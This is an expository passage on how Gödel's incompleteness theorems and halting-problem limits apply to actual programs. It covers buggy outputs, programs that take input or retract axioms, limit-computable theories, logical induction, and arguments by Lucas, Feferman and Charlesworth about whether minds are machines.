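Assuming unlimited time and memory makes negative results stronger, which Feferman describes as the point of Turing's idealisation. The assumption is harder to justify when the question is what an actual computer asserts. A computer with fixed memory and no input has only finitely many possible internal states. It must eventually halt or start repeating itself, so it prints only finitely many different sentences.

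Limited memory makes no difference for Q, because any computer can print its seven axioms, but it does matter for PA. Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of any finite number of its own axioms. It follows that no finite number of them implies all the rest, because otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. A computer that prints the axioms of PA until its memory runs out therefore asserts only part of PA, even if we include everything that follows from the axioms it prints. To attribute all of PA to it, we have to imagine the same program running on a machine with unlimited memory.

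We also have to assume that the hardware never fails. Holub (2020), in *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic*, stresses that a Turing machine is a mathematical object, like a number, and that only this object corresponds to a formal system. To get from a physical device to a Turing machine, we have to describe the device by a finite list of states and rules, which he considers "close to hopeless" for things like brains. For an ordinary computer we usually have the program's text, but the device can still depart from it. If an electrical fault makes a computer print a false equation, the equation is an output of the device but not of the program.

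### A program that asserts that 91 is prime

Suppose a program prints the heading "Results", followed by nine sentences. They are the seven axioms of Q, the equation 2 + 2 = 4, and, because of a programming mistake, "91 is prime". The program then halts without withdrawing anything. The heading is not a sentence of arithmetic, so we discard it. None of the nine sentences is the negation of another.

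The language of Q has no word for "prime", so the last sentence reads

91 ≠ 1 ∧ ∀x∀y(x × y = 91 → (x = 1 ∨ y = 1)),

where 91 stands for 0 with 91 S's in front of it. But 91 is 7 × 13, and a contradiction follows in a few steps.

1. 7 × 13 = 91, by calculation from the axioms of Q.
2. 7 × 13 = 91 → (7 = 1 ∨ 13 = 1), from "91 is prime", with 7 for x and 13 for y.
3. 7 = 1 ∨ 13 = 1, from lines 1 and 2.
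4. 7 ≠ 1, because 7 = 1 would imply 6 = 0 by the first axiom of Q, and the second axiom rules that out.
5. 13 ≠ 1, for the same reason.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict line 3, so the closure of the nine sentences contains every sentence of arithmetic, including 2 + 2 = 5, which the program does not print.

Any false sentence of the same form would also have contradicted Q. As Raatikainen notes, Q refutes every false sentence stating that all numbers have some property that can be checked by calculation, since one counterexample is enough. Some other false sentences are consistent with Q. Suppose that instead of "91 is prime" the program had printed that FindContradiction halts when it searches the proofs of PA. If PA is consistent, this is false, but no calculation refutes it, because the sentence doesn't specify when the search ends. By the second theorem, we can then add it to PA, and so also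 to Q, without creating a contradiction.

We can avoid the contradiction by using a proof checker. Suppose the program has to supply a proof in Q for each of its sentences, and we count only the sentences whose proofs pass the check. The axioms pass, since each is its own one-line proof, and 2 + 2 = 4 passes with a short calculation. "91 is prime" fails, because it is false and Q proves only true sentences. The consequences of the eight remaining sentences are exactly the theorems of Q, so the first theorem applies, and Q's Gödel sentence can never pass the check. The checker imposes this limit even if an AI model or a mathematician supplies the proofs. It also rejects some truths that have nothing to do with Gödel sentences, such as the law that x + y = y + x for all x and y, which Q doesn't prove. A checker for ZFC would accept that law, but we would then be relying on the consistency of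 ZFC.

We can also take the nine sentences alone, without their logical consequences. This list is incomplete because it contains neither 3 + 3 = 6 nor its negation, which has nothing to do with Gödel. It also doesn't contain Q in the relevant sense, since it has Q's axioms but not Q's other theorems. The programmer could add Q's Gödel sentence as a tenth line.

| What counts as asserted | Includes 3 + 3 = 6 | Includes "91 is prime" | Consistent | First theorem applies |
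|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sentences and their consequences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The eight checked sentences and their consequences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The nine sentences alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |

To predict what the program prints, we should use the list of nine sentences. The closure of all nine is useful for warning anyone who believes everything on the list. Gödel's theorem applies only to the checked theory, which we obtained by discarding one of the program's outputs. The theorem implies that the program never asserts Q's Gödel sentence with a correct proof in Q, but to find out whether the program asserts that sentence at all, we have to read the nine lines.

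### The same theorems, found in different ways

Once we have made these choices, the conversion preserves the set of theorems, but not how the program finds them. For example, one program may look for theorems of PA by checking every string of symbols in order. Another may start with an interesting sentence and work backwards towards the axioms, sometimes returning to the first program's method so that it misses nothing. With unlimited time, both print the same theorems. In practice, the second might prove that x + y = y + x within a second, while the first would never reach a proof.

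The text of the program is lost too, and Gödel's method needs it to construct a Gödel sentence, even though the output alone determines which sentences are missing. Benacerraf points out that if someone gave him a machine in a sealed box, he would have no reason to think he could work out its program by watching its output.

Feferman therefore accuses both sides of the debate about minds and machines of equivocating between how a mathematician's mind works and the totality of what it can prove. He compares this with linguistics. Linguists want to know how speakers produce correct sentences, and a list of all the correct sentences would not explain how they do it. Someone who believes the mind is a machine presumably wants to explain how people come up with proofs. Feferman thinks that if a formal system is part of that explanation, its axioms and rules would constrain the mathematician, who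 would still have to choose each step.

The usual reply is that only the totality matters for a limit on output. However cleverly the program searches, it cannot reach a sentence outside the closure. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, says he is concerned only with outputs, with "extension, not intension". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, explains that the argument from Gödel is aimed at the weak claim that some machine could produce the same results as a human mind, perhaps by quite different means. If no machine can produce those results, none can produce them the way people do.

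The reply is correct about limits, but it doesn't remove Feferman's objection, and Koellner himself denies that matching outputs adequately explains what it would mean to mechanise the mind. Two processes must work differently if they differ in what they can produce, but they may have nothing else in common even if they can produce exactly the same things. For example, a program that lists exactly the sentences mathematicians can prove would not explain how a mathematician finds a proof.

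## When the assertions change: input, learning and retraction

The program that printed nine sentences took no input while it ran and retracted nothing. Other programs take input from users, keep adding to the claims they accept, or retract a claim when it causes problems. To apply Gödel's theorems to such a program, we have to decide which of the assertions it makes at different times belong to the formal system.

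### Programs that take input

The axioms and rules of a formal system fix its theorems permanently, and the system takes no input. Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, regards this as the basic flaw in arguments from Gödel against machine minds, because a Turing machine can read input and behave differently as a result. A formal system therefore describes the machine at one moment at best.

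Yee compares the argument to a trick with photographs. A man claims that no photograph can capture how he looks. When someone hands him a photograph of himself, he objects that it doesn't show him holding a photograph. That is true, but the photograph was accurate when the photographer took it. Suppose that a formal system F captures exactly what a certain woman can prove. We explain F to her, including what its symbols mean, and she sees that F's Gödel sentence is true. In Yee's view the explanation has changed her. She now corresponds to a larger system, F plus the explanation, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop that system from proving F's Gödel sentence. A machine given the same explanation could change in the same way.

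Lucas had already noticed that a machine cannot take its own performance into account "without thereby becoming a different machine". He thought this set machines apart from conscious minds, which can reflect on themselves and remain the same. Yee answers that people change too. Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as the same machine. A program's text need not change when it stores and uses new information, so we could equally call it the same machine with more information.

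Yee adds that people also need the explanation. If someone rewrote PA in arbitrary Chinese characters without telling us what they stood for, we could hardly find its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. But we can find the sentence with less help than Yee suggests. Q has only seven axioms, so once we know which characters stand for the logical symbols, a program can try one translation of Q after another and search for proofs of the translated axioms. If the system contains Q, the search succeeds, and the program can then construct a Gödel sentence mechanically. That sentence is true only if the system is consistent, which the search doesn't show. Knowing what the characters mean helps with this, because people who understand the axioms and see that they are true can conclude that they are consistent.

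Taking input doesn't by itself free a program from Gödel's theorems. If a user types in a single fact, we can write it into the program's text and get a program that takes no input. If the input is an endless stream that another program could produce, we can combine the two programs into one. The sentences that the combined program prints form a listable set. If their consequences are consistent and include Q, they have a Gödel sentence, which the combined program never prints.

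A program can receive input that no program could generate. For example, a tape could have a 1 in the nth square if the nth sentence of arithmetic is true, and a 0 if it is false. A very short program could read this tape and print the true sentences one by one. Its output would be true arithmetic, to which the first theorem doesn't apply, but the program would only be copying answers from the tape. Uncomputable input can also be of no help with arithmetic. A program that reports the results of an endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly assert a set of sentences that no program could list on its own.

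We have to attribute a formal system to a program together with a particular input, not to the program alone. Suppose we instead collected everything that the program prints on any input. A program can list this collection by trying all finite inputs. But if the original program repeats whatever sentence a user types, the collection contains every sentence and is inconsistent.

### Programs that extend themselves

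A program can also add to its assertions without any input, by working out what its current system cannot prove. Lucas considers a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which constructs the Gödel sentence of its current system, adds it as an axiom, and repeats this as often as required. A machine could also start with PA and add the consistency sentence of its current system in each round. As we saw earlier, a single program can list all the added axioms, so together with PA they make up one formal system, T. If PA proves only truths, so does T. T therefore doesn't prove Con(T), so no round will produce it. Lucas correctly notes that the same is true of his machine, as long as a program can list the added axioms. The point also covers a machine that rewrites its own program by a fixed rule, because an ordinary program can imitate it by storing the changing program text as data.

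A program could skip the rounds and assert the consistency of everything it will ever assert, since a program can contain a copy of its own text. Its axioms would be those of PA plus one stating that the system with exactly these axioms is consistent. This formal system contains PA and proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent, and the extra axiom is false. The machine that works in rounds avoids this because each new axiom is only about the earlier axioms.

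### Axioms on trial

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that can retract axioms as well as add them. According to Lucas, the machine would occasionally add as an axiom a statement it had neither proved nor disproved, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, the machine would drop it and add its negation instead.

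Lucas objects that the machine can't adopt every undecided statement, because it would then adopt both a Gödel sentence and its negation. If it adopts whichever of the two it meets first, it may adopt the negation, which is false but never leads to a contradiction, so the machine will need careful rules for choosing. Once it has them, he says, we can set about "doing a Gödel on this system, as on any other".

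That would be correct if the machine never dropped anything. A program can list every axiom the machine ever adopts, but this includes the ones it drops later, so the list may well be inconsistent. We want a list of only the axioms the machine keeps for good, and there may be no program that produces it.

### Answers that settle in the end

Logicians worked out an exact theory of such machines a few years later. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) considered programs that answer "yes" or "no" and may change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer must be correct, but we may not know that it is the last. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, published in the same journal issue, described the idea as an infinite sequence of guesses that are all correct and the same from some point on. A set is *limit-computable* if some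 program eventually settles, for every candidate, on the right answer about whether it is in the set.

The halting problem gives a simple example. A program called NeverHalts takes the text of any machine and runs the machine step by step on a blank tape. It prints "never halts" after each step until the machine halts, and "halts" from then on. Here are its answers about the two-state machine from earlier, the altered version that moves back and forth forever, and the 215-state machine, which halts only if ZFC is inconsistent.

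| Machine | After step 5 | After step 6 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | never halts | halts | halts |
| Altered version | never halts | never halts | never halts |
| 215-state machine | never halts | never halts | never halts, if ZFC is consistent |

All the final answers are correct, so the machines that end up with "never halts" are exactly the ones that never halt. No program can list those machines, even though NeverHalts is an ordinary program of a few lines. NeverHalts can't identify which of its "never halts" answers are final. If it could mark those answers as it printed them, another program could collect them and list the machines that never halt.

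NeverHalts settles on the right answer about the 215-state machine, although ZFC cannot prove that answer if ZFC is consistent. It does the same for a machine that searches for contradictions in any other consistent formal system. But NeverHalts starts with "never halts" for every machine that takes at least two steps, so from that answer we can conclude only that the machine hasn't halted yet.

The program also shows what is wrong with Lucas's last reply to Rogers. We can turn NeverHalts into a formal system by Feferman's method, which collects all the sentences a program prints and adds their logical consequences. The resulting system contains both "never halts" and "halts" for the two-state machine, so it is inconsistent. If we keep only the final answers, we get a consistent set of true sentences, but no program can list it. Neither set is a consistent formal system, so neither gives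 Lucas a Gödel sentence to use against the program.

### How far trial and error reaches

Putnam showed that the limit-computable sets are exactly those that we can define in both of two ways, using only relations that a program can check:

- x is in the set if and only if there is a number a such that, for every number b, R(x, a, b)
- x is in the set if and only if, for every number a, there is a number b such that S(x, a, b)

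A program that settles gives both definitions. The final answer about x is "yes" exactly when there is a stage after which every answer is "yes". Because the program settles, this is equivalent to saying that every stage is followed by a later "yes".

For the other direction, we rewrite the second definition as a condition for x being outside the set: for some a, no b satisfies S(x, a, b). A program can then test two kinds of claim, that a certain number a puts x in the set and that a certain number a keeps x out. A single b can refute a claim of either kind. The program goes through the claims in a fixed order, the two about 0, then the two about 1, and so on, and answers according to the earliest claim it hasn't refuted. At least one of the claims is true. The program eventually refutes all the claims that come before the first true one in this order, and from then on its answer is right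 and never changes.

NeverHalts changes its answer at most once. Putnam also found that the sets that allow some fixed limit on the number of changes are exactly those we can build from finitely many recursively enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not".

Trial and error can't answer some questions. Suppose a program could judge whether a machine prints only finitely many 1s when run on its own text, revising its answer as it goes but, for every machine, eventually settling on the correct one. Write another program, D, which takes the text of a machine, follows the first program's successive answers about that machine, and prints a 1 each time the current answer is "yes, only finitely many". Now run D on its own text. If the answers about D settle on "yes", D prints infinitely many 1s. If they settle on "no", it prints only finitely many. Either way the final answer is wrong, so the first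 program can't exist. Because arithmetic can express questions of this kind, true arithmetic is not limit-computable.

The same trick fails against NeverHalts. We can write a machine that halts as soon as NeverHalts prints "never halts" about it. But NeverHalts then changes its answer to "halts", and the machine can't start again once it has halted.

### Experimental logics

In 1975 Robert Jeroslow applied trial and error to whole theories, which he called *experimental logics*. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* defines an experimental logic as a relation that a program can check: "at time t, the logic accepts y as a justification of the sentence x". A sentence is *recurring* if, however long we wait, the logic will again accept some justification for it. It is *stable* if, from some time on, the logic always accepts the same justification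 for it. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the limit-computable sets.

A logic can fail to converge if it adds the current answers of NeverHalts to PA as axioms. A justification at time t is then a proof from PA and the answers after step t, and the sentence 0 = S0 has one at every time. After a million steps, for example, the axioms still include "never halts" for a machine that will halt at step 1,000,001, and PA refutes that axiom by calculation. NeverHalts corrects this answer one step later, but by then the answer for another machine is a new false axiom. So 0 = S0 is recurring, although no single proof of it lasts. The stable sentences are exactly the consequences of PA and the final answers, and they are all true.

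According to Godziszewski, no convergent logic has exactly these consequences as its theorems. A program can therefore settle which sentences are axioms of this theory, but not which are theorems. He also shows that the theory stays the same if we add to PA only those "never halts" sentences that PA leaves undecided, and concludes that undecidable sentences "are not algorithmically learnable". This is true of the theory as a whole, but the undecided sentences of this form are themselves a limit-computable set, because a program can call each one undecided until it finds a proof or a refutation in PA.

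The obstacle is a theorem of Jeroslow's. If a consistent, limit-computable theory contains PA and all of its own logical consequences, then it lacks some true sentence of the form "this machine never halts". A variant of the program D gives a short proof.

1. Suppose that T contains every true sentence of this form, and take a program that settles which sentences are in T.
2. Let D print a 1 whenever this program's current answer is that T contains the sentence "D prints only finitely many 1s". Call that sentence A.
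3. If the answers settle on "yes", then T contains A. After some stage the answer is always "yes". This is a true sentence of the "never halts" kind, since it means that a search for a later "no" goes on forever, so T contains it too. PA can derive from it that D prints infinitely many 1s, so T also contains ¬A and is inconsistent.
4. If the answers settle on "no", then T does not contain A. But T contains the true sentence that the answer is always "no" after some stage. PA can derive from it that D eventually stops printing 1s, which is A, so T contains A after all.

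Both cases are impossible, so T lacks at least one such sentence.

### What becomes of incompleteness

Jeroslow's theorem doesn't imply that T is incomplete, because T might contain the negation of the missing sentence. In fact, PA has consistent, complete, limit-computable extensions. Applying Rogers's idea to every sentence in turn produces one.

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
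2. Accept A₁ together with PA, and search for a contradiction. If one turns up, accept ¬A₁ instead.
3. Treat A₂ in the same way, with PA and the current choice about A₁ as the starting point. If the choice about A₁ changes, start again with A₂.
4. Continue like this through the list, and search for contradictions at every level at once.

The choice about A₁ changes at most once. The choices about the first n sentences change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times in all, because they run through the possible combinations in order and never go back, so every choice eventually stops changing. The final choices are consistent with PA and with each other, and for each sentence, they include either it or its negation.

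Gödel's first theorem, even with Rosser's improvement, does not hold for such theories. It assumes that a program can list the axioms. In *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, Salehi and Seraji (2015) conclude that we can't weaken this assumption if we assume only that the theory is consistent. They also identify mistakes in two published proofs of the opposite conclusion.

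A version of Craig's trick gives these complete theories axioms that a program can identify with at most one change of answer per sentence. The new axioms are the sentences A ∧ k = k for which the procedure accepts A at every stage from k onwards. The equation k = k only records the number k, so these axioms have the same consequences as the original choices. The program provisionally accepts every sentence of this form, and drops it for good if the procedure rejects A at stage k or later.

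Lucas's worry about Rogers's machine is justified here. If ¬Con(PA) comes before Con(PA) on the list, and no earlier choice decides the matter, the procedure accepts ¬Con(PA) and never finds a reason to drop it. We could move Con(PA) to the front, but by Jeroslow's theorem the finished theory will still lack some true sentence of the form "this machine never halts" and, because it is complete, will contain the false sentence that the machine halts. No calculation exposes the mistake, because the false sentence sets no time limit for halting.

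If we rule out mistakes of this kind, incompleteness holds again. *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic* (Kikuchi and Kurahashi, 2017) proves that an extension of PA is incomplete if its axioms are limit-computable and it never implies that a machine halts when it doesn't. Salehi and Seraji proved this independently. The table compares the cases for theories that contain PA.

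| What a program can do with the axioms | What we assume about the theory | Can it be complete? |
|---|---|---|
| List them | It is consistent | No |
| Settle which sentences they are | It is consistent | Yes |
| Settle which sentences they are | It is consistent and never falsely implies that a machine halts | No |
| Neither of these | It is true arithmetic | Yes |

The first and third rows are the two lowest levels of a hierarchy. Salehi and Seraji's theorem also covers theories whose axioms take longer chains of "for every" and "there is" to define, if we assume the theory is right about correspondingly more complicated sentences. True arithmetic is outside the hierarchy because no formula of arithmetic defines it. Salehi and Seraji also found that at higher levels an assumption somewhat weaker than soundness still guarantees an undecided sentence, although no program can construct one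 from the theory's definition.

The second theorem changes in a similar way. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, describe a complete, consistent, limit-computable extension of PA that proves its own consistency, and credit Jeroslow with the first example. The construction puts Con(PA) first on the list. PA can prove that the procedure never turns a consistent set of choices into an inconsistent one, so it proves that if PA is consistent, the finished theory is too. Since the finished theory contains Con(PA), it proves its own consistency. Its consistency sentence describes the axioms using the procedure rather than a program that lists them, so the properties of Prov that Löb required can fail.

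This theory proves a true sentence about its own consistency, but it also proves a false one about whether some machine halts. Chao and Seraji show that a limit-computable theory that avoids such errors cannot prove that it avoids them. In *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) study further how the difficulty of defining a theory affects whether it can prove its own soundness.

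### Machines that contradict themselves

A machine could also escape Gödel's theorems by being inconsistent, since it would then prove its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are such machines. Lucas answers that people's contradictions are mistakes "rather than set policies", since people try to remove the ones they notice. Someone whose mind worked like an inconsistent formal system would be prepared to say anything.

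He then considers an inconsistent machine with a rule that stops it from asserting a contradiction. Whenever the machine has proofs of both a sentence and its negation, it might reject the longer proof. Or it might keep its axioms and rules in a fixed order and reject whichever comes last among those that led to the contradiction. Lucas finds both rules arbitrary because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. He says such a system will have "ceased to be a formal logical system".

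Suppose that the machine follows the rule about longer proofs and that its underlying system F is inconsistent, so that F proves every sentence. A program can find out whether the machine keeps A or ¬A by searching through F's proofs in order of length, with ties in alphabetical order, until it finds a proof of one or the other. The search always ends, so the machine asserts exactly one of A and ¬A for every sentence A. Suppose that it also keeps the seven axioms of Q. If its assertions included everything that follows from them, they would form a consistent and complete formal system containing Q, which is impossible. So the machine must assert some sentences and also deny something that follows from them.

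Lucas's complaint is therefore correct about every machine that has this rule and keeps the axioms of Q. But it is awkward for his own argument, which started from the claim that every machine is an instance of a formal system. This one follows fixed rules, so it is a machine too. To exclude it as a model of the mind, he has to argue that no rational person reasons as it does. Perhaps he can, but that argument would rest on a view about rationality rather than on Gödel's theorem.

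According to Lucas, people deal with a contradiction by giving up the faulty axiom altogether, as mathematicians did with the early, inconsistent theory of sets. He thinks a machine that corrected itself this way would still be subject to Gödel's results. That is true if the machine starts with finitely many axioms and only drops them. It eventually stops dropping axioms, and the finitely many that remain define a formal system, even if nobody can tell that the last change has happened. The first theorem applies to that system if it is consistent and contains Q. But if the machine keeps adopting new axioms forever, as Rogers's machine does, it may end up with a theory that no program can list.

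### Probabilities in place of assertions

A program can also give each sentence a probability that changes as the program runs, instead of asserting the sentence outright. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this for every sentence of a formal language such as that of PA. A separate process slowly supplies the program with theorems, and the aim is to assign good probabilities before the proofs arrive. For example, if no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the program learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the statement that a particular distant digit is a 7.

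Ordinary probability theory can't handle this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Given PA, 1 + 1 = 2 implies any true statement about a particular digit of π, so that statement would have to be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2 even before anyone had calculated the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with one about a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the program's probability for the sentence on a given day is the share's price. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount. Each day, a trader's gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems supplied so far haven't ruled out.

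They derive from this criterion alone that every probability approaches a limit, and that the limits obey the usual laws of probability. The limit is 1 for a theorem, 0 for a sentence PA refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for an undecidable sentence.

To see why, suppose the price of an undecidable sentence A rose towards $1, so that the price of ¬A fell towards zero. A trader could buy a share of ¬A when the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The shares would cost less than $1 in total. PA never proves A, so the accounts must always allow for the possibility that ¬A is true and that each share is worth $1. The trader's possible profit would grow without limit while the possible loss stayed below $1, which the criterion forbids.

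A logical inductor for PA therefore never becomes certain of Con(PA) and never rules it out. The criterion doesn't determine where between 0 and 1 the probability ends up. PA's Gödel sentence gets the same limiting probability as Con(PA), because PA proves that the two are equivalent. But for any computable bound on proof length that grows with the number of days, however fast, the probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction within the current bound approaches 1. This holds even if checking all those proofs would take far longer than the program has had.

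Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. It is still a useful test case for Gödel's theorems, because we have to choose the probability at which the program counts as asserting a sentence. If we require a limit of 1, the program asserts exactly the theorems of PA, and the first theorem applies. If we require only a limit above 0.9, it may also assert Con(PA), but its assertions need not include everything that follows from them. For example, two sentences could each have a limit of 0.92 while the sentence that joins them with "and" has a limit of 0.85, so the program would assert each sentence but not the combined one.

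## Limits that hold for every program

A program that Gödel's theorems don't cover, such as one that contradicts itself or prints no sentences of arithmetic, still has limits. The halting problem concerns programs of every kind, and a limit much like Gödel's follows directly from it. Feferman (1995) states this limit in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of a book by Roger Penrose.

We can give every program a number. Let A be a program that takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if program q never halts on input n. Then for some number k, program k never halts on input k, and A does not halt on (k, k).

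Here A gives the answer "never halts" by halting. If a program prints its answers instead, we can write a second program that runs the first and halts only when the first prints "never halts". The proof is a version of Turing's diagonal argument.

1. Write a program that takes a number n, runs A on (n, n), and halts if A halts. This program has some number, k.
2. Program k therefore halts on k exactly when A halts on (k, k).
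3. Suppose that A halts on (k, k). By step 2, program k halts on k. But A halts only if the program in question never halts, so this is a contradiction.
4. So A does not halt on (k, k), and by step 2, program k never halts on k.

The proof requires only that A's "never halts" verdicts are never wrong. A may use any method, with or without axioms, rules of inference or proofs, and it may contradict itself on every other subject. In Feferman's summary, "soundness of A implies incompleteness of A".

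For example, let A be a loop detector that runs program q on n, stores every configuration, and halts if one recurs. If A halts, q runs forever on n, because a machine that returns to an earlier configuration repeats itself forever. A detects the altered two-state machine from earlier, which moves back and forth between two squares. Program k runs the loop detector on program k itself. The detector's store keeps growing, so no configuration of program k ever recurs. Program k therefore runs forever, and the detector does not detect it.

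We could repair the detector by making it halt at once on (k, k). The repaired detector is still never wrong, so it misses some other program. Every detector that is never wrong misses infinitely many cases. If one missed only finitely many, we could add them all as exceptions, and the resulting detector would contradict the theorem.

No similar limit applies to the verdict "halts". A program that runs q on n, and reports "halts" when q halts, is never wrong and identifies every case in which q halts.

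### Silence, error or a change of mind

A program that answers questions about halting with "halts" or "never halts" can't answer every question correctly without ever changing an answer. If it could, it would identify every program that runs forever and no others, which no program can do. So it must have at least one of the faults in the table.

| What the program sometimes does | Example |
|---|---|
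| Stays silent | The loop detector |
| Gives a wrong answer | A program that waits for a million steps and answers "never halts" if nothing has happened |
| Changes its answer | NeverHalts, the trial-and-error program from earlier |

An answer of "don't know" counts as silence. Any mixture of faults the designer chooses affects infinitely many questions, though the faults may still be rare. If only finitely many questions were affected, we could store the right answers to them and remove the faults.

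People who write software to check other software often prefer that it give no answer rather than a wrong one. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a tool from a team coordinated by Microsoft Research that finds proofs that certain operating system programs halt. Another team's tool finds proofs that certain practical programs never halt. If a tool that looks for programs that never halt is never wrong, it must miss some of them, but it may work well on the programs people actually write.

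Turing defended letting machines make mistakes in a February 1947 lecture (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland 2004) on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. He considered an argument against intelligent machines. No machine can sort the formulas of certain logical systems into provable and unprovable ones, so a machine built for this purpose must sometimes give no answer. According to the argument, a mathematician would search for new methods and eventually reach a decision.

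Turing replied that we could let the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we readily give them another chance, but the machine would probably get "no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought several theorems came close to proving this but put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes "no pretence at infallibility".

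The theorems support the slightly weaker conclusion that an infallible machine must leave some questions unanswered. A machine that leaves some hard questions unanswered might still be intelligent. Allowing errors isn't enough to make a machine intelligent, since a program that answers at random also makes them. The important considerations are how often the machine errs and whether anyone can catch its errors.

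### How this differs from Gödel's theorem

Gödel's first theorem, with Rosser's improvement, assumes that F is a consistent formal system containing Q. The theorem about programs assumes only that A's "never halts" verdicts are correct. For systems that contain Q, as we saw, consistency guarantees that these verdicts are correct. Feferman credits the general form of this observation to Hilbert.

Other programs have no such guarantee. A program that prints only "the two-state machine never halts" is consistent but wrong, because that machine halts after 6 steps. So for programs in general, we have to assume that the verdicts are correct, and we can't establish this by checking that they never conflict.

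The conclusions differ too. F neither proves nor disproves Rosser's sentence, whereas the theorem about programs implies only that A fails to give the correct verdict on program k. A program that also prints "halts" might wrongly print it about program k, since we assumed nothing about "halts" verdicts. Gödel's second theorem also has no counterpart here, because a program that answers questions about halting may have no way to state its own consistency.

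Feferman points out that the theorem is very close to a general form of incompleteness established by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1943. Kleene's notion of a formal system is broad and mainly requires that a program can list the "provable formulas". The formulas can even be pairs of numbers, with (q, n) meaning that program q never halts on n. If we count a pair as provable when A halts on it, A is a formal system in Kleene's sense. We still have to assume that A is correct whenever it halts, so calling A a formal system makes no difference to this limit.

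### Which questions, and whose limit?

The theorem is no reason to expect a program to fail on any particular question that interests us. Program k is an artificial case that we construct from A's own text. Many famous problems are also questions about halting, because a program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. As Charlesworth notes, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that the search never ends.

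The limit also depends on unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory and no input must eventually halt or repeat itself, so a loop detector with enough memory of its own would in the end give the right answer about every such machine. But even 300 bits of memory allow about 10⁹⁰ configurations, so the detector could take far too long to be practical.

The theorem also does not show that people escape the limit. We worked out that program k never halts, and A cannot, but we relied on the assumption that A is never wrong. Given the same assumption, another program can construct k from A's text and print that k never halts. Neither we nor that program can draw the conclusion without the assumption.

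The theorem also applies to a person if all of their "never halts" verdicts are correct and some program could list them. It doesn't apply if no program could list them, but the proof doesn't show that this is true of anyone. Penrose, who put the theorem in this form, needs further arguments to conclude that mathematicians are not programs.

### Reasoners who make mistakes

People make mistakes, so a theorem about verdicts that are never wrong doesn't apply to them directly. Charlesworth drops this assumption. For any program P that answers questions about halting, however badly, a program can construct another program, P′, from P's text. P′ obtains a copy of its own text, runs P on the question of whether P′ halts, and does the opposite of what P answers.

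- If P answers "halts", P′ runs forever.
- If P answers "never halts", P′ halts.
- If P gives no answer, P′ waits forever.

P therefore gives either a wrong answer about P′ or no answer. For example, if P is the program that waits for a million steps, P′ is still running after those steps. P then outputs "never halts", and P′ halts. Only P's first answer counts, so P is still wrong even if it later outputs "halts".

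Charlesworth's *Comprehensibility Theorem* is about any person or machine that can prove enough about P to settle a question P doesn't answer correctly. Suppose Alice can prove whether P answers wrongly when asked if P′ halts and, if so, what P answers. If P's answer is wrong, the other answer is right. Otherwise, P gives no answer, and P′ never halts. In both cases Alice can prove whether P′ halts and also prove that P doesn't give the right answer, even if she is wrong about everything else.

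As Charlesworth states the theorem, Alice must be able to prove, for each program, whether P errs about it. This is a strong requirement, because if P always answers "halts", she would need to know exactly which programs halt. However, the argument uses only the case of P′, and Charlesworth notes that the requirement could be much weaker.

Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, asks what follows if a program could simulate human reasoning. Gödel had argued in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some problems of arithmetic are unsolvable for it, but he assumed that human reasoning is consistent. Charlesworth's theorem replaces the mind with an "agent", which can be a person, a team or a machine. Each question presents the agent with two sentences, "program p halts" and "program p never halts", and the agent has to choose one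 without outside help. Again, only the first answer counts. At least one of these statements is then true:

- No program reproduces the agent's answers.
- For some program p, the agent does not choose the true sentence.

If both were false, the program that reproduced the agent's answers would solve the halting problem. The theorem also shows that if a program S reproduces the agent's answers, the agent does not choose the true sentence about S′.

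The agent has to choose between two sentences because otherwise it could succeed trivially by answering "true" to every sentence. It would then accept every truth about halting, along with every falsehood, and a very simple program could reproduce its answers.

Suppose S simulates Alice. She may fully understand S′. She can see that it will run forever if she chooses "halts" and will halt if she chooses "never halts". If she says nothing, S′ never halts, but she can't say so without making it false. Her friend Bob can watch her and then give the right answer. Charlesworth adds that Alice might even accept the true sentence if someone presented it to her alone. So the question about S′ is not unsolvable in Gödel's sense, which requires that no human proof could ever settle it. The theorem also covers Alice and Bob as a team, but then someone outside the team may be able to answer.

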